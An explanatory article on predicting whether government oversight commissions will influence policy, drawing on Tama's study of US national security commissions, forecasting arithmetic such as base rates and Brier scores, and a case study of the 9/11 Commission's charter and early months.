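# Predicting whether a new oversight commission will matter from its founding charter

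## Commissions, charters and what counts as influence

An oversight commission is a group that a government appoints to examine a problem and report on it, usually without any power to act on its own recommendations. Governments set up commissions after disasters, scandals and attacks, and in quieter times to work out a policy or put off a hard choice. Some commissions have led to new laws and even a new government department, while others published reports that officials ignored. A commission's founding document, or charter, sets out its task, powers and resources before it begins work, and may be a statute, an executive order, a resolution or adopted terms of reference. How well a reader can predict a commission's influence from its charter has become a practical question now that governments have founded bodies to oversee artificial intelligence, most of which are too young to have much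 of a record.

### Kinds of body

In a 2011 book on national security commissions, the political scientist Jordan Tama counts a panel as a commission only if Congress or the executive branch set it up for a limited time, by statute or directive, and if at least one of its members (there must be two or more) is a private citizen. The panel must have only advisory powers and be required to deliver a final report within four years. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of the book with Tama's reply, discusses two inquiries that Tama excludes. Congress's own inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 does not count because no private citizen sat on it. Tama also leaves out the report on the 1996 Khobar Towers bombing in Saudi Arabia, which he treated as the work of one man, General Wayne Downing. The reviewer Erik Dahl doubts this exclusion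 because Downing led a whole task force.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a reference work for members of Congress, defines a commission more narrowly, as an independent body of several members that Congress establishes for a limited time to advise or commemorate. The body must report to Congress, and members of Congress must appoint at least some of its members. The report counts 174 such commissions in laws passed from 1989 to 2025. That count leaves out presidential commissions, which Tama includes. It also covers bodies that plan anniversaries, so a forecaster who treated all 174 as comparable would be grouping inquiries into terrorism with committees for presidential centenaries.

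A group's name is a poor guide to what it does. Some commissions are regulatory bodies with administrative authority, while some advisory commissions are called a "board", "panel" or "task force". Here, "task force" means a temporary group, often made up only of serving officials, that coordinates or proposes policy. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, whose current text is the United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), covers task forces by name but exempts any committee whose members are all federal officials. The Act does not require an exempt group to file a charter, open its meetings or let the public inspect its papers, so outsiders start with less information about it.

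A standing body is a permanent board, institute or panel with a continuing duty to examine or advise. The distinction between temporary and permanent bodies is not sharp, because temporary ones can be renewed repeatedly. The Act ends an advisory committee after two years by default, but the president can extend it repeatedly, two years at a time. One executive order in September 2023 extended 37 committees. Congress designed the US Commission on International Religious Freedom to last four years, but has reauthorised it periodically since 1998.

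### A charter clause by clause

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, an advisory committee may not meet until its charter has been filed. The charter must give the committee's objectives, its duties, the official who receives its advice, the agency that supports it, its yearly cost in dollars and person-years, and the expected number of meetings. The General Services Administration's guidance, *Federal Advisory Committee Charters*, names transparency and clarity as the main aims. Statutes that create congressional commissions are usually more detailed, and the Congressional Research Service's *Designing Congressional Commissions* (2022) describes their parts one by one.

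**Mandate.** The opening clause, often a single sentence, establishes the body. The list of duties that follows varies widely in length. Congress gave the Antitrust Modernization Commission four duties and told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to examine 22 factors. A narrow task is quicker to finish and touches fewer interests.

The commissions in the 2022 study had between 5 and 33 members. Typically, the leaders of both parties in both chambers each appoint some of the members, which gives those leaders a stake in the result and makes it harder for opponents to dismiss the report as partisan. But appointments take longer when many people make them, and commissions with equal numbers from each party sometimes deadlock.

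**Timeline.** Most statutes that create commissions set a series of deadlines. For the Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission, Congress allowed 60 days to appoint the members, 30 more for a first meeting and 15 months from that meeting for the report, or about a year and a half in total. A short deadline can bring the report out before political attention fades, though it somewhat reduces the quality of the work, and a new commission may need six months or more to find members, staff and offices. If the report is due on a fixed calendar date, any delay in setting up shortens the time for research. Counting from the first meeting protects that time, but a late start then delays the report.

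**Information rights** are legal powers to obtain documents, testimony or technical access. A commission without them depends on what the agencies and companies it investigates choose to hand over. Congress commonly authorises commissions to request information from federal agencies, but *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions* (Straus and Wolanin, 2022) points out that Congress seldom gives them any means of enforcing those requests. The paper found only 12 commissions since 1989 with power to issue subpoenas (orders to testify or produce evidence), and several of those powers were limited. The National Gambling Impact Study Commission, for example, could demand documents but could not compel witnesses. Congress has also tried publicity instead of compulsion, requiring one commission on veterans' care to report every 30 days on how well the agencies were cooperating.

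**Staff.** Statutes rarely set the number of staff. They usually authorise hiring, cap salaries and let the commission borrow employees from federal agencies. Most commissioners serve without pay, so staff do much of the daily work, and a commission with too few of them may produce a late or thin report. Borrowed employees save money but may come from the agency under investigation. Congress therefore barred NASA from lending staff to any commission that investigates a human spaceflight accident.

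**Budget.** Commissions cost from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million. The figure in a charter can mislead, because a law that authorises spending does not normally supply the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding a Congressional Advisory Commission* (2026) gives two examples of delay. The Afghanistan War Commission waited more than a year for access to its first funds after Congress appropriated them. Congress authorised a commission on the US Olympic movement in October 2020 but did not fund it until March 2022, and the commission began collecting documents only in March 2023. The source of the money also affects independence. A body that must ask for a second year's funding has a reason to be cautious in its first-year report, as one observer thought the Commission on Obscenity and Pornography had been.

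A commission's charter names who receives its report and when, and sometimes requires interim reports or draft legislation. A report sent to both Congress and the president reaches more people who could act on it than one sent to a single office. But what the recipient must do next probably matters more than who receives the report. In most cases Congress has no duty even to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service. For panels that advise the president, the United States Code requires the president or a delegate to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction within a year of the panel's public report. The rule for the commissions on closing military bases was far stronger. Once the president approved their list, the closures took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list.

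The veterans' commission had to close 60 days after its report, which left no one on its payroll to press for the recommendations.

### What a charter leaves open

A charter sets the number of seats and says who appoints the members, but the members are often unknown when the commission is founded. Qualification clauses narrow the field only a little. Nobody can enforce vague clauses, and overly exact ones shut out good candidates.

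Drafters also cannot make commissioners agree by writing a voting rule into the charter. Congress required 11 of the 17 members of a commission on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to support anything in its report. Such a rule can produce a broad consensus, or a report that omits the most important issues. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 9/11 Commission and a later commission on weapons of mass destruction both reported unanimously without a supermajority rule.

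The charter also doesn't specify whether members will campaign for their proposals afterwards. Harold Brown, who helped lead a 1990s commission on the intelligence agencies, told Tama that getting anything through Congress takes a "full-court press", and admitted that his commission had not made one. Tama concludes, in a passage that Holsti and colleagues quote, that the conditions of a commission's creation "do not dictate its impact". Andy Wright makes a similar point about legitimacy in his introduction to a survey of investigative commissions by Tonckens and Szilagyi. A charter settles only a commission's design, but legitimacy, he writes, depends on how design, personnel and the investment of stakeholders work together.

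### Four meanings of influence

People who disagree about whether a commission mattered are often measuring different things. The most common measure is adoption, a government's formal acceptance of a recommendation in law, order or policy. Tama checked whether the government had at least partly adopted a commission's main proposals within two years. He defends this measure by arguing that a commission has usually disbanded before anyone carries out its proposals, so it cannot influence that stage.

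Implementation means carrying out a commission's recommendations, and it can fall well short of adoption. Amy Zegart, a scholar of the intelligence agencies, applied this stricter test to intelligence commissions of the 1990s and found very little influence. In Holsti and colleagues, Tama replies that her standard explains part of their disagreement and that the calm of that decade explains another part. Adoption can also be partial, as when Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence that the 9/11 Commission had asked for but gave it weaker powers than the commission wanted.

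In a third, causal sense, a commission has influence if it changes something that would otherwise have stayed the same. A match between its report and a later law is not enough to show this, because most commission proposals are older than the commission. The idea of a national intelligence director, for example, goes back at least to a 1971 report. Officials may also found a commission to get backing for something they already want. According to Tama, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger sponsored a 1983 commission on the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut to advance reforms he favoured. Tama grants that originality is rare but argues that some ideas win wide support only after a prestigious bipartisan panel has endorsed them unanimously. That is plausible and would count as influence in this sense, but showing it requires evidence about what politicians would have done without the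 panel.

Finally, ideas can go unused for years before someone takes them up. The Hart-Rudman Commission, a panel on national security, proposed a homeland security agency months before the attacks of September 2001. The proposal gained its main Senate champion only after the attacks, and a Department of Homeland Security followed. The influence of the Iraq Study Group of 2006 is more disputed. President Bush and Congress passed over most of its main proposals, but senior officials from Barack Obama's campaign told Tama that they had based Obama's plan for ending the war on its report. The reviewer Glenn Hastedt thinks Tama gives the group too much credit. The officials' testimony deserves some skepticism because a candidate benefits from a plan with bipartisan origins, but most claims about late influence lack such direct evidence.

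The four meanings of influence can give very different results for the same commission. Suppose a commission on harbour safety makes ten recommendations, and the transport ministry adopts eight within two years. Port authorities carry out three. Ministry officials had already drafted seven of the eight before the commission first met. Eleven years later, after a ferry sinks, parliament enacts one of the two proposals that the ministry had refused, a public register of near-collisions. The commission's adoption rate is 80% and its implementation rate is 30%. The share of recommendations adopted because of the commission is between 10% and 80%, depending on whether the ministry would have gone ahead with the seven drafts without its endorsement. The commission's most lasting contribution may be the register, which any study that stopped after two years would count as a failure. A usable forecast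 therefore has to specify one of these meanings and a closing date.

### Base rates, odds and scores

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar to the new one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a forecaster finds 40 comparable commissions and that governments adopted the main proposal of 12:

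base rate = 12 / 40 = 0.30

Choosing the reference class takes judgement. Tama found that commissions founded after a crisis were more influential, so they might be a better comparison for a new crisis commission than all commissions together. But a narrower class has fewer cases, and a rate based on five cases is mostly noise.

The next step is to adjust the base rate for what the charter contains. This is easiest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not; a probability of 0.30 is odds of 3 to 7. The adjustment uses a likelihood ratio, which is how common a feature is among the successes divided by how common it is among the failures. The rule is:

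posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Say that 6 of the 12 successful commissions had subpoena power, and 7 of the 28 unsuccessful ones. The rates are 0.50 and 0.25, so the likelihood ratio is 2:

3/7 × 2 = 6/7, which is a probability of 6/13, or about 0.46

A direct count confirms it, since 13 of the 40 had the power and 6 of those succeeded. The formula becomes useful when there are several features and too few past cases share all of them for a direct count. The forecaster can then multiply the ratios, provided the features are independent among the successes and among the failures. Charter features often aren't independent in this way. Commissions with large budgets tend to have large staffs, so multiplying a ratio for each would count much the same evidence twice.

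Once the outcomes are known, the Brier score measures how good the forecasts were. It is the mean squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. For a forecaster who gave 0.8 to something that happened and 0.3 to something that did not:

((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

Answering 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25. In the invented class of 40, giving each commission the base rate of 0.30 scores 0.21, and reading the charters is worthwhile only if it produces a lower score. Forecasting 0.46 for the commissions with subpoena power and 0.22 for the rest lowers the score only to about 0.20, so a feature that doubles the chance of success can still leave most of the uncertainty in place.

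## What statistical studies of commissions found

Few real figures exist to replace the invented ones. Most research on commissions consists of case studies, and the few scholars who counted outcomes across many commissions counted different things. The fullest attempt to explain why only some commissions influence policy is Jordan Tama's study of American national security commissions. Its statistical chapter, *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), covers all 51 that reported between 1981 and 2006. Tama knew of no earlier study that had rigorously tested the sources of a commission's influence statistically.

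### Fifty-one national security commissions

Besides counting the main proposals that the government adopted within two years, Tama interviewed 209 people, including commissioners, their staff and officials responsible for the subjects the commissions had examined. He asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from one (none) to five (very large), and averaged their answers to get its policy impact score. The reviewer Loch Johnson, writing in Holsti and colleagues, gives a median score of 2.95 and a range from 1.33, for a commission that reported in 1992 on the assignment of women in the armed forces, to 4.61, for the 9/11 Commission.

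Tama hypothesized that a commission would have more influence if it followed a crisis, if the executive branch rather than Congress created it, or if its mandate was narrow. In the opening chapter of *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, he defines a crisis as a disaster or a government scandal, because political pressure itself is hard to measure. A crisis commission responds to such an event, while an agenda commission advances a policy goal without one.

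The reasoning behind these hypotheses is that a crisis makes the status quo unpopular, so politicians look for proposals. The executive branch can appoint members faster than Congress can, and its panels tend to be less polarised, so they are more likely to agree on a report while politicians still want to act. A narrow task makes it easier for members to agree unanimously and to campaign for their proposals.

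He also tested a rival explanation, that commissions with more expertise have more influence. He examined a second rival explanation, that commissions rarely cause policy change, only through eight case studies of panels on terrorism.

The statistical tests supported all three hypotheses, as Tama (2011) reports in *Implications and the Effort to End the Iraq War*, the book's last chapter. He concludes that most commissions owe their impact more to political credibility than to specialised knowledge, and that this credibility comes from members' independence and stature and from including both parties. A later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, makes the same argument about crises and adds that presidents can use commissions to gain power over agencies, because the reforms that commissions inspire often centralise policy making. For this article, Tama (2013) extended the data, published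 as *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009*, to January 2009.

There is some evidence against the credibility part of Tama's argument. *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (Miller and Reeves, 2017) reports four survey experiments on how the public reacts to different kinds of presidential action. The results challenge the idea that people see presidential commissions as more credible or effective, and suggest that a president can use one to look active without being penalized for inaction. But the experiments concern a president's decision to appoint a commission, while Tama's argument is mostly about what happens later, when a bipartisan panel gives politicians a unanimous report. That argument could still hold if the public is indifferent to the appointment.

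A government's motive for founding a commission is a poor guide to the result. After inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, President George W. Bush created a commission in February 2004 to examine what the intelligence agencies knew about foreign weapons programmes. It was led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman. Tama thinks Bush mainly wanted to relieve political pressure. The commission made 74 proposals in March 2005, and within a year the FBI had a national security branch, which its director had opposed, and the Justice Department had a national security division. A Justice Department official told Tama that the reforms "wouldn't have happened but for the commission", and a senior FBI official agreed that Bush had pressed for reorganisation because of the commission.

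This is unusually good evidence of causal influence, because the FBI had resisted the change and its officials had little reason to flatter the commission. The case also shows how much happened after the commission was founded. Bush ordered the heads of agencies to explain how they would carry out each proposal, and Frances Fragos Townsend, the White House adviser on homeland security, met with them often to push the proposals they disliked. Someone reading the executive order in 2004 could have known about the scandal and the choice of an executive commission, but could not have foreseen Townsend's meetings.

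Fifty-one cases is a small sample for separating the effects of three features. If each feature is either present or absent, there are eight possible combinations, with an average of about six commissions each. The features also tend to occur together. After Al Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa in August 1998, an executive panel under Admiral William Crowe examined the bombings, and its report led to better embassy security. A congressional commission on terrorism, under Paul Bremer, did not produce reform. Crowe's panel had a narrower subject as well as a different creator, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of who creates a commission. It can also be hard to classify who created a commission. Johnson points out that Congress established the 1995-96 Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence by statute, but the executive branch chiefly guided it.

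### How large the differences are

The direction of these effects is clear enough, and the commonly quoted figures for their size appear in *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. According to the memo, Tama found that executive commissions formed after a crisis had about half of their recommendations implemented on average, while commissions formed without a crisis had around 31% fully adopted.

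The memo's wording calls for caution because Tama counted full or partial adoption, not implementation. The two groups also differ in two ways, since one is both executive and post-crisis, so the gap of 19 percentage points does not isolate the effect of a crisis. Congressional commissions formed after a crisis, such as the 9/11 Commission, belong to neither group.

Tama has published a different comparison himself. In Just Security's *How a January 6 Commission Can Succeed*, written when Congress was considering an inquiry into the 2021 attack on the Capitol, he reports that commissions with unanimous reports see about half of their most important recommendations adopted. For commissions with dissenting opinions the figure is about one third. Roughly two thirds of commissions report unanimously, which implies an overall average:

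(2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 4/9, or about 44%

About 70% of the commissions would have to belong to the more successful group for groups at 50% and 31% to average 44%. That is possible, but the 31% may count only proposals that the government adopted in full. Until someone puts both figures on the same scale, they should be reported no more precisely than "about half" and "about a third."

All of these numbers are average shares of proposals. They do not give the chance that a commission will matter, which depends on how adoption is spread across commissions. Imagine that every commission makes four main proposals. If the government decides on each one independently, with a 50% chance of adoption, the chance that it adopts at least one is:

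1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94

If a commission makes four proposals, each with a 31% chance of success, and the decisions are independent, there is a 77% chance that at least one succeeds. If governments instead accept or reject whole reports, that chance is only 31%, or 50% when the average success rate is 50%. An average of 31% is therefore compatible with anything from a 31% to a 77% chance that at least one proposal succeeds. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 1% at an average of 31% and 6% at an average of 50%.

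Political scientist Thomas Wolanin's 1975 book on presidential commissions used something close to the "at least one" test. It traced the government's response to 99 commissions and, according to Tama's summary, found that the executive branch or Congress acted on an important recommendation from roughly half. This figure measures something different from the 50% for executive crisis commissions, because Wolanin required action on only one important recommendation. About half of the commissions still failed that test. Either governments of that period adopted fewer proposals than later ones did, or successes clustered in certain commissions, or Wolanin had a stricter idea of what was important. Tutchings's 1979 book on more than 100 public commissions instead looked at whether the president supported the recommendations, for instance by proposing legislation, and how Congress responded.

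By a rough calculation, a gap of 19 points would help a forecaster only modestly. Suppose there were 25 commissions of each kind and the share of proposals adopted had a standard deviation of 35 points within each group, which is plausible if shares range from 0 to 100%. The standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, so the true gap could lie anywhere from about zero to nearly 40. Even if it were exactly 19, the groups would overlap heavily. Someone who picked one commission from each group and bet that the crisis commission had done better would win about 65% of the time, if the shares roughly followed a bell curve.

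### Which predictors a reader can see at the founding

Some of the conditions that Tama connects with influence exist when a government founds a commission, and others appear a year or two later. The table groups them by timing.

| Predictor | Visible at founding? | What Tama reports |
|---|---|---|
| A recent disaster or scandal on the subject | Yes | More influence |
| Creation by the executive branch | Yes | More influence |
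| A narrow mandate | Yes, though readers may disagree about what is narrow | More influence |
| Expertise | Partly, once the members have names | Matters less than political credibility |
| Members who hold no public office | Partly, if the charter bars serving officials | Makes consensus more likely |
| A unanimous report | No | About half of key proposals adopted, against a third after dissent |
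| A campaign for the proposals | No | More influence |
| A champion inside government | Not reliably; some appear only after the report | Necessary for adoption |

Unanimity makes a difference of about 17 points, close to the 19-point difference between executive crisis commissions and commissions without a crisis. A forecaster who waits for the report therefore learns roughly as much from whether it is unanimous as from the two most useful facts about the founding. Part of the difference may come from the subject, since members agree more easily on reforms that few people oppose. Tama warns that adopting bland recommendations is no great achievement.

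A charter can influence unanimity a little through its rules on who may serve. Tama argues that serving politicians and senior officials bring the interests of their party or administration with them, while people out of office are freer to look for common ground. James Baker, who co-chaired the Iraq Study Group, told Tama for *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011) that it helps to have "has-beens" on commissions because they have no political axe to grind. The drawback of leaving out serving members of Congress is that they can push proposals into law themselves.

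The number of recommendations in the eventual report is also unknown at the founding, but it may not matter much. The reviewer Erik Dahl asked whether commissions do better with fewer recommendations, and Tama answers in Holsti and colleagues that his data give no clear evidence of this. Journalists and members of Congress rarely discuss more than a handful of proposals from any report, so he advises commissions to put a few in the executive summary and talk about those.

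A forecaster might hope to use six charter features: deadline, budget, staff, information rights, membership and reporting duties. Tama's hypotheses directly concern only membership, through the question of expertise. The case for executive commissions depends partly on speed, which is related to deadlines, but a commission's actual speed is not the same as the deadline in its charter. Johnson quotes Tama's average cost of $3 million per commission, but that average doesn't show whether more expensive commissions did better. None of the hypotheses concerns subpoena power, the number of staff or the duty to reply.

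Those features may still be useful. In the mid-1970s GAO, the auditing office of Congress, recommended that laws creating study commissions set out a programme for the executive branch to evaluate the commissions' recommendations and carry out those with merit. The idea is sensible and may work, but it was design advice, so a forecaster who raises a probability because a charter contains such a clause is relying on judgement and individual cases. Tama's data files are public, so anyone willing to look up 51 charters and add these features could test whether they matter, though with so few commissions only a large effect would show.

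### The dispute with Zegart

Amy Zegart's research on intelligence reform appears to contradict Tama's, even though he built his dataset partly on commission data she shared. Her stricter standard and the quiet decade she studied explain part of the disagreement, but her own figures suggest there are other reasons.

Zegart (2007) reports tracking every unclassified recommendation for intelligence reform from 1991 to 2001, a total of 340 from twelve studies. Agencies fully implemented only 35 of them, about 10%. Another 37 led to some action short of full implementation, and 268, or 79%, led to no action.

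Many of these studies did not come from commissions as Tama defines them. Zegart included the FBI's own strategic plan, the Clinton administration's initiative on reinventing government, and think tank task forces such as those of the Council on Foreign Relations. She also counted every recommendation, an average of 28 per study, while Tama looked at the main ones. If politicians discuss only a handful of proposals from each report, most of the 28 will fail even when the commission's main proposals are adopted. Recommendations published close to September 2001 also had little time to be adopted before her count ended.

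Allowing for these differences, Zegart and Tama roughly agree that most proposals fail in quiet periods. Zegart found some action on 21% of all recommendations, and the figure quoted from Tama for commissions without a crisis is 31% of a more selective list. They differ more about what follows a crisis, which Zegart's count ends too early to cover. Tama points to the intelligence reforms after the September 2001 attacks and after the errors about Iraqi weapons. For an agenda commission with a long list of recommendations, a forecast of implementation should start nearer to Zegart's 10%.

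### What the interview scores can bear

Johnson objects to the policy impact scores, each of which averages two to twenty interviews, with a median of six. He worked for the Aspin-Brown Commission as an assistant to its chairman, Les Aspin, and thinks the commission's score of 2.78 is too low. He credits it with quiet changes inside the intelligence agencies, such as consolidating satellite surveillance and disclosing the total intelligence budget. Bremer's commission on terrorism scored higher, at 3.08, although by Tama's account the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the following year and a half.

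Johnson is clearly attached to his old commission, but the arithmetic supports his argument. Suppose that people who rate the same commission typically differ by about one point. A score based on two interviews then has a standard error of 0.71, and one based on six has a standard error of 0.41. The two commissions' scores differ by 0.30, which is less than either standard error. The gap between 4.61 and 1.33 is far too large to explain this way, so the scores can probably separate the most influential commissions from the least influential, but the order in the middle is mostly guesswork.

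The ratings are not fully independent either. The number of raters per score ranged from two to twenty, with a median of six, so the 51 scores required at least 220 ratings. Tama interviewed 209 people, so some of them must have rated more than one commission, and a generous rater would have raised several scores together. Tama reports a response rate of 79% for the extended dataset, so people who declined to take part are a smaller worry.

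Tama replies in Holsti and colleagues that the interviews capture the kind of hidden change Johnson has in mind, because officials who worked on a subject would know what a commission had altered behind the scenes and would include it in their ratings. This is a fair defence of interviewing officials and a good reason to use their ratings alongside the count of adopted proposals, but it does not address the problem of interviewing only two.

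Neither measure is well suited to a commission that prevents action. In the mid-1960s, some members of Congress wanted legislation against the harmful effects of automation, and President Lyndon Johnson appointed a national commission to study the issue. It found that automation does not reduce the total number of jobs. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Breaking the Entitlements Deadlock with a Presidential Commission*, which considered the proposed laws damaging, this finding helped defuse the issue. If so, the commission had real influence, mainly by helping to keep Congress from passing a law. A count of adopted proposals would miss this influence, though officials who remembered the episode might report it.

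### Hart-Rudman before and after September 2001

The Hart-Rudman Commission, led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, shows how much a result can depend on when someone checks it. Its January 2001 report opened with a warning that a direct attack on Americans on American soil was likely within 25 years. The *New York Times* published no article on the warning at the time, and President Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney declined a briefing on the recommendations. Because it was an agenda commission with a very broad subject, a forecaster using Tama's predictors would have expected little from it. That forecast would have looked right for the eight months before the September 11 attacks.

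After the attacks of 11 September, journalists returned to the Hart-Rudman commission's report. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the Senate committee on governmental affairs, called Hart and Rudman to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. In November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which brought together some 22 organisations and 180,000 employees. A congressional aide told Tama, "If the commission hadn't existed, the department wouldn't exist." The route from the report to Lieberman's bill is well documented, but one aide's opinion doesn't settle whether Congress would have created the department without the commission, because pressure to reorganise was intense in 2002.

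The law came 22 months after the report, just inside a two-year window. If the attacks had happened six months later and Congress had taken as long to respond, the same proposal would have counted as a failure, even with an identical charter. Any forecast for an agenda commission therefore implicitly includes a forecast of whether a related disaster will happen before the closing date. For most subjects, that chance is small and hard to estimate.

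In comparing crisis and agenda commissions, Tama sorts them by the conditions in which governments create them, so Hart-Rudman counts as an agenda commission even though it owed its success to a later crisis. Such successes raise the average for agenda commissions, which therefore overstates how well commissions do when no crisis occurs.

### Who gets a commission, and where

Tama expects his argument to hold for other subjects, and he thinks that commissions in other countries also often have a substantial impact after a crisis, but his statistics don't test either claim. One prominent counterexample is the commission that President Johnson created under Governor Otto Kerner of Illinois after the Detroit riots of 1967. It was an executive commission formed in a crisis, and its report sold more than two million copies, but according to Tama it produced no significant policy changes. The report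 blamed white society for the conditions in black neighbourhoods and implied that Johnson's social programmes were not working. Tama suggests that national security reforms are easier because they seldom affect most Americans so directly.

Wolanin's and Tama's studies also cover only commissions that were appointed, so they leave out every disaster after which a government chose not to appoint one. Governments do not make that choice at random. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2010) used British data to model when politicians appoint inquiries into public crises. Short-term blame avoidance, the amount of media attention and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision.

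Studies that include only disasters followed by an inquiry have a selection problem. Heavy media attention may lead a government both to appoint an inquiry and to change the law, so reform could follow many inquiries that had no effect of their own. Suppose governments appoint inquiries after 10 of 20 disasters, and reform follows 6 of those 10. If reform also follows 5 of the 10 disasters without an inquiry, the inquiries explain little of the reform. A study of only the first 10 would find a success rate of 60% but could not show that reform was almost as common without an inquiry. Tama's case studies partly address this problem because in each he asks whether the commission was directly responsible for the change.

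The problem is less serious for a forecaster than for someone deciding whether to create a commission. If reform follows 60% of inquiries after disasters, 60% is a reasonable starting point for the next one, whatever caused the reforms. But that rate may mislead if the reasons for appointing inquiries change. *A Theory of Commission Influence* (Tama 2011) lists motives that earlier scholars identified, including gathering ideas, building consensus, defusing public pressure and heading off an unwanted initiative. A president who already wants a reform can choose a quick executive panel with a narrow task, and such panels may succeed partly because the president wanted the reform. If a later president appoints the same kind of panel without wanting the reform, it will probably achieve less.

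Comparing American states avoids part of this problem, because many of them consider the same policy at about the same time. Ritchey and Nicholson-Crotty (2014), in *"Blue Ribbon" Commissions, Interest Groups, and the Formulation of Policy*, studied laws that require insurers to cover autism treatment. They analysed which states created task forces on the question between 2001 and 2010, what the task forces recommended, and which states eventually passed a law. They expected weaker interest groups to favour task forces as a way to get an issue onto the agenda, and powerful groups to oppose creating a task force but use it to hinder change once it existed.

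A recommendation from a task force greatly increased the likelihood that a state would adopt the law. Once the analysis accounted for the recommendation, neither the insurance industry nor the autism advocacy groups had a direct influence on adoption. Both had influenced which task forces were created and what they recommended, and the industry appears to have had the larger effect. Some task forces may have recommended the law because they saw that legislators were ready to pass it, so the recommendation may not have caused all of the difference. The recommendation was the most useful predictor in the study, but it becomes available only when the task force reports. On the founding day, a forecaster would have to predict the recommendation first, and knowing how much access the insurers had would help.

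## The 9/11 Commission

The National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, usually called the 9/11 Commission, investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 and reported in July 2004. Its policy impact score of 4.61 is the highest in Tama's data. Yet only one of Tama's three predictors, a recent crisis, was in its favour. The other two predicted less impact, because Congress created the commission and gave it a very broad mandate.

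### The charter

President Bush signed the commission's founding statute, *Public Law 107-306*, on 27 November 2002. The commission had ten members, none of them serving officials and no more than five from one party. The president chose the chairman, and the Democratic leader in the Senate chose the vice chairman. The Republican and Democratic leaders in each chamber each chose two of the remaining eight members.

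The final report was due after 18 months, on 27 May 2004. According to *Without Precedent* (Kean, Hamilton and Rhodes, 2006), a memoir by the commission's eventual leaders, Republicans wanted a report within a year and Democrats wanted to allow two years, which would have put the deadline just after the 2004 presidential election. The compromise put it in the middle of the campaign.

The commission could draw up to $3 million from the budget of the intelligence programmes it would investigate. That matches the average cost of the commissions Tama studied, but this one had far more to cover. The statute listed intelligence, law enforcement, diplomacy, immigration and borders, terrorist financing, commercial aviation and congressional oversight, plus anything else the commission found relevant.

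The commission's rights to information were unusually strong. Agencies had to supply information on request as far as the law allowed, and courts could punish anyone who defied a subpoena. Issuing a subpoena required either the agreement of the chairman and vice chairman or six votes. Negotiators had argued over whether five votes should be enough, which would have let either party issue subpoenas alone. The commission was to report to the president and Congress, but neither had a duty to reply. It would close within 60 days of reporting.

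### A forecast for the founding day

Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, became chairman, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, vice chairman. Their memoir's first chapter is called "Set up to fail". Kean explains in the History News Network's *When Government Writes History* that this was because the subject was controversial, party leaders picked five people from each side, and the report was due in election season. People in Washington expected the commission to split by party, leak secrets, lose access to documents or alienate the victims' families.

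Tama's results came out only in 2011, but they help to reconstruct what a sensible forecaster might have said in 2002. The even party split and the election would have justified putting the chance of a unanimous report at, say, one half, below the usual two thirds. With Tama's adoption rates of about a half after a unanimous report and a third after dissent, the expected share is:

(1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1/3) = 5/12, or about 42%

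The crisis should raise this figure, while the congressional origin and the broad mandate should lower it. A forecaster who thought these roughly cancelled out might have given each main proposal a 40% chance of the government at least partly adopting it within two years. Congress adopted the best-known proposal, a national intelligence director, in five months. On that proposal the forecast scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. One miss doesn't make the forecast unreasonable, because events with a 40% chance happen often.

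This reconstruction still involves some hindsight, because Tama's 51 commissions include the 9/11 Commission. Without it, congressional commissions and broad mandates would look worse and a crisis would look slightly less helpful, so the forecast would probably be lower.

The better signs were outside the charter. The White House had opposed an independent commission for months, arguing that it would distract from the war on terrorism. Victims' families held a large rally in Washington in June 2002 and lobbied members of Congress. In September the White House reversed its position and credited the families for the change, and the Senate voted 90 to 8 for a commission. Anyone following the news in November therefore knew that an organised and sympathetic group had already made the White House back down once. That justified a higher forecast that the commission would matter, though the size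 of the increase would have been a guess.

### What changed after the founding

Bush first chose Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, as chairman. Kissinger withdrew on 13 December 2002 rather than liquidate a consulting firm whose clients had interests in American foreign policy, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported. The first vice chairman, the former senator George Mitchell, had left two days earlier.

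These resignations probably changed how the commission worked. In the Wilson Center's *9/11 Twenty Years Later* (2021), Hamilton recalls that Kissinger made clear there would be one chairman and Hamilton would be "very much a vice chairman". Kean instead promised in their first call that the two would make every decision together. They turned down television interviews unless the programme invited both, and other members began appearing in pairs from opposite parties. Kean doubts the arrangement would have worked with Mitchell.

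Kean and Hamilton first met on 18 December, without offices, staff or security clearances. By March 2003 they warned that the $3 million would last only until August, and all ten members asked for $11 million more, according to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Lieberman Seeks Funds To Keep 9-11 Commision* (2003). Time (2003) reported that the White House had dismissed the request. About a week later Bush moved $9 million to the commission, according to the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to the Speaker* (2003). Congress soon granted the full amount. A final $1 million in 2004 brought the budget to about $15 million, five times the figure in the charter. The staff grew to nearly 80.

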